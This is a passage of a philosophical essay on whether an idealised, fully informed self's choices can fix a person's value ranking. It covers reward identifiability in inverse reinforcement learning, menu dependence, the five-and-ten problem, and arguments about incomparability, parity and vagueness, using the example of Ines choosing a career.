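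The definition of the idealised self supplies such an assumption by stipulating that this self makes no errors. It also removes uncertainty about beliefs, which is a problem for observers of ordinary agents. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies what an AI might do when its behaviour only partly reveals its model of the world. But nobody can observe a fully informed agent. To predict what the idealised Ines would choose, we have to start from the actual Ines and decide which of her choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem arises at that step.

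Skalse and colleagues work out exactly what an agent's behaviour would leave open about its rewards, even if the agent never erred. If we know every optimal action in every state, we can still assign any long-run value to each state, and make the other actions worse by any amount and in any order. Optimal behaviour reveals only what ranks top in each state, just as one choice from a menu does. In states the agent never visits, the rewards are almost entirely unconstrained.

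Another source of ambiguity is potential shaping, which shifts reward from one time to another. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for going from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount applied to the next step. Without discounting, this could add 10 points for entering a library and subtract 10 for leaving it. The additions cancel along the way, so all courses of action from the same starting point change by the same amount. If Ines's values concern whole lives, this ambiguity is harmless because it doesn't change how she ranks them.

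*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward function that fits an agent that randomises but takes better actions more often. How often the agent takes each action shows how much better one action is than another in the long run, but not how the reward is spread over time. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), data on such agents cannot rule out potential shaping, however rich the data is, when rewards can depend on both the state and the action. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for a much wider class of state and action spaces, and adds that rewards can also vary freely where the agent never goes.

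Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, are closer to the position of someone trying to idealise Ines, because they learn only from imperfect agents. They assume a limit on how far each agent's behaviour falls short of optimal, and keep only the reward functions consistent with that limit. Each additional agent can rule out more reward functions. If the agents are varied enough, they can approximately recover the rewards that would make an ideal agent's behaviour optimal, even if none of the agents is close to ideal. But the limits are assumptions of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann thought unavoidable, and a constant reward still fits all the data.

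These ambiguities often don't matter in practice. In their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) find the same identification problem in inverse reinforcement learning and in the branch of economics that infers preferences from choices over time. They also describe a system that learned travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. Skalse and colleagues explain that this is possible because most kinds of data are good enough for finding the best policy in the environment where the agent was observed.

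Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on where an action leads, a reward learned in one environment may be essentially unconstrained wherever a new environment works differently. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) illustrates a related problem with two small grids that have the same features in different layouts. Feedback from one layout identifies a reward that works in both, but even unlimited feedback from the other is compatible with rewards that fail when the agent switches layouts. The remedy is to use several different environments. Similarly, an observer who wants to know how Ines ranks law and music needs to see what she would choose from menus without medicine.

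## Does removing the best option change how the others rank?

What Ines would choose without medicine shows how she ranks law and music only if removing medicine doesn't change that ranking. Suppose both her parents are doctors. While medicine is on offer, she thinks it would be brave to turn it down for music and feeble to turn it down for law, so she ranks music above law. If the medical school withdrew its offer, choosing either would no longer mean turning medicine down, and she would prefer law because it pays better. She would then choose law from the three remaining offers, although music came second when there were four. No choice could have shown that music came second, because she takes medicine whenever it is available.

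How she ranks two options depends on what else is available, which is called menu dependence. Removing options one at a time or offering them in pairs is a reliable way to find a ranking only if the ranking isn't menu-dependent.

### Apples, tea and cocaine

*Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen 1993) gives the best-known cases against this assumption. A woman at a dinner table can take the last apple in the basket or take nothing. She would like the apple, but it is rude to take the last one, so she takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. Her choices violate alpha, one of the conditions in the Arrow–Sen theorem, because she takes an apple from the longer menu but refuses the same apple when the menu is shorter. But nobody who knew about her manners would call her inconsistent.

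In Sen's other example, as Bossert and Suzumura (2008) retell it in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, a distant acquaintance invites someone to tea, and she accepts. If he instead offers her a choice of tea or cocaine, she stays at home. She likes tea as much as before, but the offer of cocaine has taught her something about the house she would be visiting.

Sen concluded that the idea of internal consistency is "essentially confused". To tell whether someone's choices are consistent, we need to know something besides the choices, such as her objectives, values or norms. If we have to know what someone values before we can interpret her choices, the choices alone can't define her values.

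Full information removes part of the problem. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, point out that the woman invited to tea is worried about what sort of person her host is, which we can describe without mentioning the menu. The menu is only evidence about him, so a fully informed woman wouldn't need it. But the woman with the apple cares about not taking the last one, which we can't describe without mentioning what else is in the basket.

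They find the same contrast in two older examples by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. A diner offered steak or fish orders fish, but switches to steak when the waiter adds that the kitchen also has frog's legs and snails, because in his experience only good restaurants serve those, and he trusts only good restaurants to cook steak. In the other example, an arbitrator considers how far each party to a dispute falls short of the most it could have got. If one party's best outcomes become impossible, that party has less to be disappointed about, so the arbitrator moves the settlement in the other's favour, even though the original settlement is still possible.

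Full information should remove menu dependence that comes from ignorance, but not menu dependence that comes from norms or a concern about disappointment. A fully informed diner already knows how good the steak is, so he orders the same dish whether or not frog's legs are on the menu. Likewise, a woman who already knew whether her host kept cocaine would not need the offer to find out. But the woman at the dinner table leaves the apple because she knows it is the last one, and the arbitrator isn't missing any facts either.

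### A polite guest and three slices of cake

Suppose a guest likes cake, and the more the better, but always takes the second-largest slice to be polite. Baigent and Gaertner (1996), in *Never Choose the Uniquely Largest*, characterise the choices of someone who follows nearly the same rule, except that he takes one of the largest slices when several tie for largest. With slices of size 1, 2 and 3, the guest chooses as follows:

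| Slices on the plate | Slice he takes | Slices he can politely take |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 2 |

He takes slice 2 from the full plate. If we remove it and ask again, he takes slice 1 over slice 3, which gives the ranking 2, 1, 3. If we instead offer him the slices in pairs, he takes 1 over 2, 1 over 3, and 2 over 3, which gives the ranking 1, 2, 3.

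Both rankings are complete and transitive, so an observer who used only one procedure would have no reason to suspect a problem. But the guest would most enjoy slice 3, then 2, then 1, which is the reverse of the ranking from pairs. The two rankings differ on more pairs when there are more slices. With ten slices, removal gives the order 9, 8, 7 and so on down to 1, then 10, while the pairs give 1 to 10. Both put slice 10 last but order the other nine in opposite directions, so they differ on 36 of the 45 pairs. More information wouldn't help, since the guest can already see all the slices.

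### Putting the setting into the option

The standard reply is that we have described the options badly. The guest objects to taking the largest slice, not to slice 2 itself, and slice 2 is the largest on one plate but not on another. If we describe each slice by its size and by whether it is the largest on its plate, the four plates contain four options: slice 1, which is never the largest; slice 2 when it isn't the largest; slice 2 when it is the largest; and slice 3, which is always the largest. His choices then fit one ranking, with slice 2 first when it isn't the largest, slice 1 second, and both ways of taking the largest slice below them.

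These choices settle five of the six pairs, four directly and one by transitivity. They don't show whether he would rather take slice 2 when it is the largest or slice 3 when it is the largest. No plate could settle this, because slice 2 can't be the largest on a plate that also has slice 3.

The reply creates a problem if we add too much to the description. Bhattacharyya and colleagues consider making the whole menu part of each option, so that slice 2 from the full plate and slice 2 from a plate of two become different options. Each option then belongs to only one menu, so inconsistent choices are logically impossible, but choices from different menus also can't be combined into a ranking.

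On the ordinary description, consistent choices from Ines's 11 menus of two or more offers settle all six pairs. If every offer on every menu counts as a separate option, there are 28 options and 378 pairs, and the same 11 choices settle only 17, because each choice again shows only which offer ranks top on its own menu.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose a method that allows anything between these extremes. For each option, the theorist states which changes of menu matter to choosing it. For example, taking slice 1 from a plate with slice 2 counts as the same option as taking it from a plate with slice 3, because it isn't the largest slice on either plate. The result is the usual theory if no change of menu matters, while any choices are consistent if every change does. However, the theorist must know which changes matter before looking at the choices. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore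 think Sen's basic argument survives, because we still need to know an agent's motives and objectives to judge whether its choices are reasonable.

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed limiting redescription by treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He imagines Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But Maurice prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks staying would be cowardly. His preferences form a cycle unless staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome. On Broome's principle, that depends on whether it is rational for Maurice to care about that kind of cowardice.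 Similarly, a guest can reasonably care about looking greedy, but presumably not about whether the plate has an odd number of slices.

This stops redescription from excusing every apparent inconsistency, but the theorist has to judge what it is rational to care about before asking what the idealised self would choose. Brandt's procedure was supposed to exclude such judgements, and many followers of Hume don't think there are any facts about what it is rational to care about. Broome argued against them that if reason allows any preference between any two outcomes, however finely described, then we can make anyone's preferences consistent by redescribing the outcomes, so the demand for consistency rules nothing out.

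The theorist could instead treat two outcomes as different whenever Ines cares about the difference. That seems a better way to define her values, since it doesn't impose anyone else's. But then what she cares about has to be a fact about her that we know independently of her choices. Someone who thinks her choices make her values what they are can't accept this, though a mentalist can.

### Taking the norm out of the menu

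Bossert and Suzumura shorten the menu instead of changing the slices. They represent a norm as a list of prohibitions, each pairing a menu with an option that the agent must not take from it. The agent's choices are norm-conditional, meaning that it takes whichever permitted options are at least as good as every other permitted option, regardless of how they compare with the forbidden ones.

The last column of the table lists the slices the norm permits the guest to take. On each plate of two slices, he can politely take only one, so his choice shows nothing about his preferences. The full plate permits slices 1 and 2, and he takes 2, so he prefers 2 to 1. That matches his tastes, whereas the pairwise ranking reversed them. But slice 3 is never permitted, so it could come first, second or last in his ranking. If we added a slice of size 4, he would take slice 3, and we would learn that he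 prefers it to 1 and 2. But however many slices we add, his choices never show how he ranks the largest, even though he would enjoy it most.

Bossert and Suzumura also find that if a transitive preference relation explains an agent's norm-conditional choices, then a complete and transitive one does too. We can therefore always assume that the guest ranks slice 3, but his choices give no evidence that he does.

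Their approach also requires the agent to obey the norm every time. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people weigh politeness against other things. Someone who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years might take the last mango, though he would leave the last pear. Another problem is that any list of prohibitions counts as a norm. If we say that everything an agent didn't choose was forbidden, we can explain any behaviour, even with a ranking on which everything is equally good. So we need to know the agent's norms from some source other than his choices, just as we needed to know which redescriptions were legitimate.

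Another model gives the guest two rankings. In *Choice via Dual Ownership* (2026), a rule assigns each menu to one of two preference relations, and the agent chooses the option that relation ranks highest. The ranking 2, 1, 3 explains the guest's choice from every plate except the one with slices 1 and 2, and the ranking 1, 2, 3 explains that one. Together they fit all his choices, but both put slice 3 last, so neither shows how much he likes cake. This kind of model seems better suited to someone who really has two sets of priorities, such as Ines if she thinks like her parents whenever medicine is on the menu and like a musician when it isn't.

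### Caring about the act of choosing

An agent may value how it chooses as well as what it gets. Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, assigns a value to choosing option x from menu A:

V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A))

Here v measures how well an option fits the agent's ideals, and r(A) is the reference option against which the agent judges any choice from the menu A. Choosing an option has positive value if the agent would be proud of the choice and negative value if the agent would feel guilty about it. If there is only one option, it is its own reference, so choosing it has value 0.

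In Ji's example, a man divides money between himself and a stranger. He expects to be selfish but would like to prefer fairness. A fair division gives each of them 5, and a selfish one gives him 6 and the stranger 4. His ideal ranking, v, counts the stranger's money. The ranking he expects to follow, u, counts his own. In this version of the model, the value of the reference is the highest total of v + u on the menu minus the highest u. Here that is 10 − 6 = 4, so choosing the fair division is worth 5 − 4 = 1.

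If we add a division that gives each of them 7, the reference is worth 14 − 7 = 7, so choosing the new division is worth 7 − 7 = 0. It is better for both people, but he gives up neither fairness nor money by choosing it, so he has nothing to be proud of. If he cares enough about pride to give up 2 units of money for it, he would rather remove the best division from the menu and then choose the fair one. Full information wouldn't change this, since he would just know in advance how proud he would be.

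In Ji's model, removing the best division doesn't change how the others rank. Every option on a given menu has the same reference, so subtracting its value doesn't change their order, and Ji assumes that the ideal ranking stays the same from menu to menu. The polite guest doesn't fit the model, because he takes slice 2 from the full plate, which includes slice 1, but takes slice 1 when those are the only two slices.

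So an agent can care a lot about which other options are available and still have a stable second choice. If Ines is like the man in Ji's example, she might take more pride in choosing law once medicine is gone, but we would still learn from that choice how she ranked law against music all along. We couldn't learn this if she is like the polite guest. Her choices can give some evidence of which person she resembles, for instance if her preference between law and music reverses when we withdraw the warehouse job. But they can't show how she ranks law and music while medicine is available.

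### Why is medicine missing?

Anyone who asks what the idealised Ines would choose without medicine must also suppose some reason why it is unavailable, and she would know that reason. If a war has closed the medical school, careers in law and music may be very different too. If an interviewer turned her down because he thought she couldn't argue, she might choose law to prove him wrong. Until the theorist says why medicine is unavailable, there may be no definite answer to what she would choose instead.

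One solution is to imagine the smallest change that makes medicine unavailable to Ines. The change must really rule medicine out but leave everything she cares about in law and music as it was. Losing her offer letter in the post wouldn't be enough, because a fully informed Ines would know about the letter and telephone the medical school. A missed deadline might work, provided that she doesn't mind having missed it.

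The tea and cocaine example needs the same care. Suppose the acquaintance would offer cocaine only if he were a different sort of person. Then the two menus belong to different situations, and a fully informed guest would go when he offers only tea and stay at home when he also offers cocaine, just as the uninformed guest does. Full information makes her choice the same in both cases only if we keep the man as he is and change only what he offers.

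The theorist could avoid the problem by asking the idealised Ines to compare law and music as she knows them, without supposing that medicine is no longer an option, but then she would be reporting a judgement rather than making a choice.

### Knowing what she will choose

If Ines knows everything, she knows which offer she will accept. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that nobody can know this while still deciding, or in his phrase, that deliberation crowds out prediction. He held that something is an option for an agent only if, as far as she knows, she might choose it. If Ines is certain that she will choose medicine, she is certain that she won't choose law, music or the warehouse, so none of them is an option for her. Medicine is her only option, so she has nothing left to decide. If Levi is right, an agent that knew everything would have no second-best option.

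Critics such as Wlodek Rabinowicz reply that being certain you won't do something is different from being unable to do it. A man who knows that his glass contains petrol is certain he won't drink it, but he still could, and he can explain why he prefers water. His certainty comes from his reasons, so it doesn't make them redundant. This reply seems right about ordinary cases, and on this view the idealised Ines can rank law and music even though she knows she will take neither.

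It doesn't cover everyone. Suppose someone choosing between law and music enjoys proving predictions wrong and always does the opposite of what she expects to do. If she believed she would choose law, she would choose music, and vice versa. She can't correctly predict her choice, so she can't have full information if that includes knowing what she will choose. The theorist could leave her choice out of the required information, arguing that she doesn't need it to compare the options. But an idealised self that knows as much as Railton's might be able to work out her choice anyway.

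The five-and-ten problem is a related puzzle from agent foundations, the mathematical study of reasoning and choice. A program can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and its goal is to get as much money as possible, so it should take the ten. It can read its own code and looks for proofs of what follows from each action. But in logic, an "if" statement with a false first part counts as true. If the program takes the five, then "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true because it doesn't take the ten.

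The program may end up taking the five because of a proof about its own behavior. Let S be the statement "if I take the five, I get $5, and if I take the ten, I get nothing". If the program finds a proof of S and acts on it, it takes the five, because $5 is more than nothing. Taking the five makes S true. The program can follow this reasoning about its own code, so it can prove that if S is provable, S is true. According to a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, any system of the usual kind that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. The program can therefore prove S, and if its search reaches that proof before any other, it takes the five.

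One reply is to add a rule that if the program ever proves it won't take a certain note, it takes that note immediately. A program that reasons consistently can then never prove which note it will leave, so the false comparison doesn't arise. But the rule works by preventing the program from proving what it will choose, so it hardly suits an agent that is supposed to know everything.

A better reply for the idealised Ines is that the program used the wrong kind of "if". To decide between the notes, it needs to know that if it took the ten, it would have $10. This fact about the note on the table remains true whichever note the program takes. It is harder to say what such facts amount to when an agent's choice follows from its own code, or from laws of nature that it knows completely. But full information has to include them if Ines is to rank anything below her first choice. She is going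 to be a doctor, so no fact about what will actually happen to her describes her life as a lawyer or a musician.

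## Would perfect knowledge close every gap in the ranking?

Suppose Ines knows exactly what her life would be like as a lawyer and as a musician, and she still can't say which is better. She may have missed something, or there may be no ranking to find. Philosophers usually approach this question through an argument about small improvements.

### The small-improvement argument

The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known version in 1986, about someone who could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Applied to Ines, it has three premises:

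1. Law is not better than music, and music is not better than law.
2. Law with an extra £100 of salary is better than law without it.
3. Law with the extra £100 is not better than music.

If law and music were equally good, anything better than law would also be better than music. Law with the extra £100 is better than law without it (premise 2), so it would also be better than music, which contradicts premise 3. So the two careers are not equally good, and neither is better than the other (premise 1).

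The same test earlier distinguished a preferential gap from indifference in what Ines prefers, but here it concerns which career is better. The version about preferences is older. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and Duncan Luce stated it in full in 1958, crediting Howard Raiffa.

If someone doubts that £100 is enough to make a career better, the argument works just as well with a larger sum. Silk argues in *Comparative Vagueness* that it can be unclear how much of a property makes a difference to a comparison, but *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* considers variants in which the improvement is huge. Anyone who thinks one career must be at least as good as the other therefore has to reject premise 1 or premise 3.

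### Does Ines just not know?

The simplest diagnosis is that one career is better, or they are exactly equal, and Ines doesn't know which. In that case she can say that she can't tell which is better, but not that neither is. At least one premise is false, whatever the truth turns out to be:

| The truth about the two careers | What is wrong with the argument |
|---|---|
| Law is better | Premises 1 and 3 are false |
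| Music is better | Premise 1 is false, and so is premise 3 if £100 more than makes up the difference |
| They are exactly equal | Premise 3 is false |

If Ines can't rank the careers because she is missing facts about them, full information closes the gap. She might not know how often she would perform, and learning this might settle the matter. But Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, doubt that hard comparisons are generally like this. No one can find out whether music is a higher art than sculpture by studying the options and asking experts. If Ines can't decide how much craft matters compared with usefulness, more facts about the careers may not help her either. A theorist could include the correct weighting among the facts she knows, but that is a fact about value, and the proposal is meant to explain such facts by what she would choose.

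### Incomparable or on a par?

Raz accepted all three premises and concluded that the careers are incomparable. If he is right, full information doesn't close the gap, and a fully informed Ines would know that neither career is at least as good as the other.

Raz thought some gaps in the ranking are part of what people value. Someone who is offered a large sum to leave his wife for a month may be indignant. Raz's explanation was that a person can have certain relationships only if he believes they can't be compared with money. He rejected the view that companionship is simply worth more than money, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. On Raz's account, an idealised self that had worked out an exchange rate between companionship and money would have lost something the actual man values.

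Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, agrees that some options are neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as each other, but denies that they are incomparable. She proposes a fourth relation, being "on a par". Her argument compares Mozart with Michelangelo and then with a series of gradually worse sculptors, ending with one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. For Ines, we can keep music fixed and cut the law salary by £100 at a time until music is clearly better. Chang's principle is that when two options are very different, a small change in one respect can't make them go from comparable to incomparable. Music is comparable with the worst-paid legal career, so applying the principle to each £100 step back up shows that it is comparable with the original one too. If none of the three usual relations holds between them, some other relation must.

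The weak point is the principle about small changes. Similar reasoning would show that nobody is bald, since losing one hair never seems to make someone bald. Perhaps there is no clear point at which the careers stop being comparable, even though they are comparable at one end of the series and not at the other.

On Chang's view, a fully informed Ines would know that the careers are on a par. Her ranking would still be incomplete in the sense used here, because neither career would be at least as good as the other. Chang later suggested that a person can create a reason to choose one of two such options by committing herself to it, but Ines would then be adding to her ranking rather than discovering more of it. The philosopher Derek Parfit similarly held that some comparisons are inherently imprecise, and he wrote that this imprecision is "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts".

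### Vague comparisons

Broome argues in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* that these cases are no more mysterious than borderline baldness. If we keep music fixed and vary the law salary, law is definitely better when the salary is high enough and definitely worse when it is low enough. For salaries in between, it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that law is better, because "better" is vague.

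Broome uses a theory of vagueness called supervaluation, which says that a vague word has many acceptable precise meanings, or sharpenings, and that a statement is definitely true if it is true on all of them. If every sharpening of "better" gives a complete ranking, each one matches a row of the table above, so the three premises are never all true together. But "law is not better", "music is not better" and "law with the extra £100 is not better than music" can each be true on some sharpenings. None of these claims is then definitely false, so Ines can't reject any one of them outright, which explains why the argument is persuasive.

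The two idealised selves in the earlier example fit this pattern, since one preferred music to law and the other preferred law to music. If we treat each self's ranking as a sharpening of "better for Ines", it is definitely true that one of the two careers is better for her, but not definite which. If we say that a career is better for her only when all her acceptable idealised selves prefer it, then neither is better, and her ranking has a gap. We can't learn which reading is correct from more information about the careers, since both selves already know everything about them.

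If Broome's diagnosis is right, full information would not settle the borderline cases, because no hidden fact makes one sharpening the right one. Ines could still decide to adopt a sharpening, as a law can set an exact age for adulthood.

Chang thinks this is a reason to reject the diagnosis. She argues that we can settle a borderline case of baldness arbitrarily, but if Ines tossed a coin and declared law better, she would still face the question of whether it was better.

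Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, reply with a series of gradually improving careers that alternate between two fields, in which none seems better or worse than its neighbours. For each neighbouring pair, we are tempted to deny that one is a good career and the other isn't, though denying this for every pair would make the careers either all good or all not good. This temptation is a typical result of vagueness, and they find that it feels no different from the original comparison. Their reply shows that vagueness can leave us as perplexed as Ines is, but not that all such perplexity comes from vagueness.

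### Broome's collapsing argument

Broome also has an argument that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. For Raz to be right, there must be legal careers that are definitely not better than music, definitely not worse and definitely not equally good. Broome calls this hard incommensurateness. If it exists, there is presumably no exact salary at which it begins or ends, so the cases would look something like this (the salaries are invented):

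| Law salary | Is law better than music? | Is music better than law? |
|---|---|---|
| Above £60,000 | Definitely | Definitely not |
| £50,000 to £60,000 | Borderline | Definitely not |
| £40,000 to £50,000 | Definitely not | Definitely not |
| £30,000 to £40,000 | Definitely not | Borderline |
| Below £30,000 | Definitely not | Definitely |

At £55,000, music is definitely not better than law, but law might count as better than music, so law seems to have the advantage. Under Broome's collapsing principle, this makes law definitely better. The principle is that if A is definitely not better than B, and it is not definitely false that B is better than A, then B is definitely better than A.

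The principle implies that law at £55,000 is definitely better than music, although the table lists it as borderline. The same reasoning rules out the band from £30,000 to £40,000. Without these two bands, the middle band would need perfectly sharp edges, which is hard to believe. Broome concludes that both questions are borderline across a single range of salaries, with no middle band.

Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, objected that the collapsing principle is dubious and that the argument is therefore unconvincing. A counterexample by Luke Elson has since persuaded Broome that the principle isn't true in every case. Elson prefers to take his holidays in large countries, but has no preference between two large countries or between two that aren't large. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is therefore definitely not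 a better destination for him than France, while France might be better than Ireland. The collapsing principle then implies that France is definitely better. But France can be better only by being large, and it isn't definitely large.

Broome replies that Elson's preference is highly contrived and that he knows of no natural property that works the same way. But Dorr and colleagues give a counterexample about weight. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a statue, and it is unclear whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The statue's original bronze is definitely not heavier than the statue, but the statue might be heavier than the original bronze, so the principle implies that the statue is heavier. By the same reasoning, the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. The statue would then have to include some of the crown but not all of it, which is certainly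 false.

In 2013 Carlson pointed out that Elson's counterexample doesn't apply to a weaker principle, under which the option with the advantage is definitely at least as good. This principle would still rule out the table. If law at £54,900 is definitely at least as good as music, then law at £55,000 is definitely better than music, so that comparison can't be borderline. But Broome sees no independent reason to believe the weaker principle once the original has failed.

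Broome also argues for vagueness because law should compare more and more favourably with music as the law salary rises from £41,000 to £49,000. If the comparison is vague, law's standing relative to music improves in the sense that law is better on more and more sharpenings. In a band of hard incommensurateness, law is definitely not better at any of these salaries, so it is harder to say in what sense its standing improves. Broome calls this evidence inconclusive because a defender of incomparability might explain the improvement in another way.

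### A boundary nobody can find

Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't know. On this epistemic view, there is an exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, and an exact salary at which law becomes better than music. The ranking is then complete, just as it would be if Ines merely lacked facts about the careers. But learning more about the careers wouldn't reveal the boundary. It depends on exactly how people use the word "better", and a tiny difference in usage would have moved it. Someone who guessed the right salary still wouldn't know it, because they would be right only by luck.

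The result for the idealised Ines depends on how we define full information. If she knows every truth, she knows the exact salary and has no gap, but no actual person could work out what she would say about the closest cases. If she knows only what someone could in principle find out, the complete ranking exists but she doesn't know all of it, so her choices may not follow it.

Suppose we raise the law salary by £1 at a time and ask several fully informed versions of Ines to stop us when law becomes better than music. If they all stopped us at the same salary, that would be good evidence of a boundary. If they stopped us at different salaries, someone who thinks informed choices only reveal values could say that most of them had missed the boundary. But if her informed choices make her values what they are, it is hard to see what could put the boundary at one of these salaries instead of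 another.

### The argument from comparative words

Dorr and colleagues defend completeness for every comparative in ordinary language, including "healthier", "funnier" and "better". If two things can be assessed for how good they are at all, they argue, then at least one is at least as good as the other. One of their examples is this inference:

- Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's.
- So Kyle's is better.

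If the papers were incomparable, the premise would be true and the conclusion false. Yet the inference seems valid, as does the same pattern with any comparative. The word "not" alone doesn't explain this, because nobody infers from "my carburettor is not part of your computer" that your computer is part of my carburettor.

An opponent could say that people who call one paper "not as good" as another assume that the two are comparable. Dorr and colleagues test this with the remark that even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, she will only get an A− for the course. If the opponent were right, anyone who thought the papers incomparable should object that the speaker was assuming something false, but the remark seems perfectly acceptable.

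They also argue from the principle that anything good is better than anything that isn't, which they call Strong Monotonicity. Suppose that law is a good career but would not be with £100 less salary, and that music is incomparable with law at either salary. If music is a good career, it is better than law at the lower salary. If it isn't, law at the higher salary is better than music. Either way, music is comparable with law at one of the two salaries, which contradicts the supposition. Defenders of incomparability could accept that a good career is always comparable with one that isn't good, but weighing law against music seems just as hard near the line between the two as anywhere else. They would also have to make the same exception for "very good", "extremely good" and so on.

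Dorr and colleagues suggest another reason the small-improvement argument is persuasive. When a hiring committee calls two candidates' CVs equally good, it would be pedantic to object that, in that case, teaching one more class would have made one CV better. In ordinary talk, "equally good" often ignores small differences, and mentioning one makes people use a stricter standard. Ines may accept premises 1 and 3 on a loose standard and premise 2 on a strict one, even if no single standard makes all three true.

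*In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg 2025) responds to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and defends the possibility of incomparability. (Carlson also made the objection to Broome.) One way to resist the principle is to define a good career as one better than some standard, such as an average career. Music might then fail to be good because it is incomparable with the average career, rather than worse or equally good. Law could be better than the average career without being better than music. This position is coherent, but anyone who takes it has to explain why it sounds so obvious that a good career is better than one that isn't good, and needs a separate answer to the inference about Taylor and Kyle.

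Even if Dorr and colleagues are right about the word "better", a theorist can still define a relation that has gaps. They allow that logicians sometimes use "at least as strong as" to mean "entails", and in many pairs of statements neither entails the other. The earlier suggestion defines another such relation, on which Ines values one career above another only when all her acceptable idealised selves prefer it.

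### Complete betterness and complete preferences

Betterness might be complete even if an agent's preferences are not. If a preference is a judgement that one option is better, Ines could be sure that law and music are not equally good without judging either to be better. Her preferences could also be complete even if betterness is not. Wlodek Rabinowicz proposes that one option is better than another if it is rationally required to prefer it, and that two options are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either. Ines could then definitely prefer music to law although the two are on a par.

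Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021), in *Consequences of comparability*, nevertheless argue that everyone, rational or not, has complete preferences. They hold that to prefer one thing to another is to like it more, and that to be indifferent is to like the two equally. "More" is a comparative, so if comparatives are always complete, preferences are too. They point out that it sounds incoherent to say that someone likes vanilla more than chocolate but doesn't prefer it, and that Finnish speakers would naturally translate "I prefer tea to coffee" with words that mean "I like tea more than coffee".

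The same reasoning implies that everyone's preferences are transitive, because "more than" is transitive. But most people's answers to Osborne and Rubinstein's holiday questionnaire were not transitive. Dorr and colleagues would have to say that these people misreported their preferences or that their preferences changed during the survey. It seems at least as plausible that people's preferences sometimes form cycles and that "prefer" doesn't always mean "like more". Dorr and colleagues advise readers who can't believe that preferences are complete to reject the link between preferring and liking more, not the completeness of comparatives.

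Dorr and colleagues answer the small-improvement argument about preferences by saying that people can be ignorant of their own minds. Someone choosing between two cuisines may detect neither a preference nor indifference and wrongly conclude that she has neither. This is plausible for ordinary people, but not for an idealised self like Railton's, which knows everything about its own psychology. If the fully informed Ines found no preference between law and music, she couldn't have overlooked one. Dorr and colleagues could still say that it is vague which career she likes more.

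Chang's argument for parity may apply to preferences more directly. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has argued that if it works for betterness, it also works for preferences, so there would be a fourth preference relation too. Broome's collapsing argument is about comparatives, so, like the argument from language, it applies to preferences only if preferring something means liking it more. Arguments that an agent with gaps in its ranking will choose dominated options or lose money are already about preferences.

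*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) treats incommensurability as a matter of what an agent prefers. For example, an agent might have to choose between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges. If it prefers neither bundle and isn't indifferent between them, the bundles are incommensurable for that agent. On this usage, full information can close a gap in the ranking only by changing the agent's preferences.

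If Ines's informed preferences determine what is better for her, then one career is better for her than another exactly when her idealised self would prefer her to have it. "Better for Ines" is an ordinary comparative, so the argument from language implies that it is complete. Someone who accepts that argument must then either accept that her idealised self's preferences are also complete or stop defining "better for Ines" by those preferences.

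## How does an agent with gaps in its ranking choose?

If preferences can be incomplete, a fully informed Ines may still have no ranking between law and music. No single utility function can then represent her preferences, but she still has to accept one of her offers. Economists have worked out how such an agent can choose, and most of the standard theory holds without the completeness axiom.

### Filling the gaps

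Suppose medicine is unavailable and Ines can choose law with an extra £100 of salary, law without it, or music. She prefers the better-paid law offer to the other, and her ranking has a gap between music and each law offer.

A completion of her ranking is a complete ranking that keeps all her preferences and indifferences and fills her gaps. The better-paid law offer has to stay above the worse-paid one, so completions differ only in where they put music. Without ties, there are exactly three: music can come first, in the middle or last. (Two more completions make music exactly as good as one of the law offers.)

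Even the two strict completions that put better-paid law first differ on second place, which is music in one and worse-paid law in the other. When Ines chose medicine from her four offers, we didn't learn what came second, but she might have had a ranking that her choice didn't reveal. Here she has no preference that settles second place, so further questions can't uncover one. If medicine is available again and she prefers it to everything else, every completion puts it first, but second place is still open between music and better-paid law.

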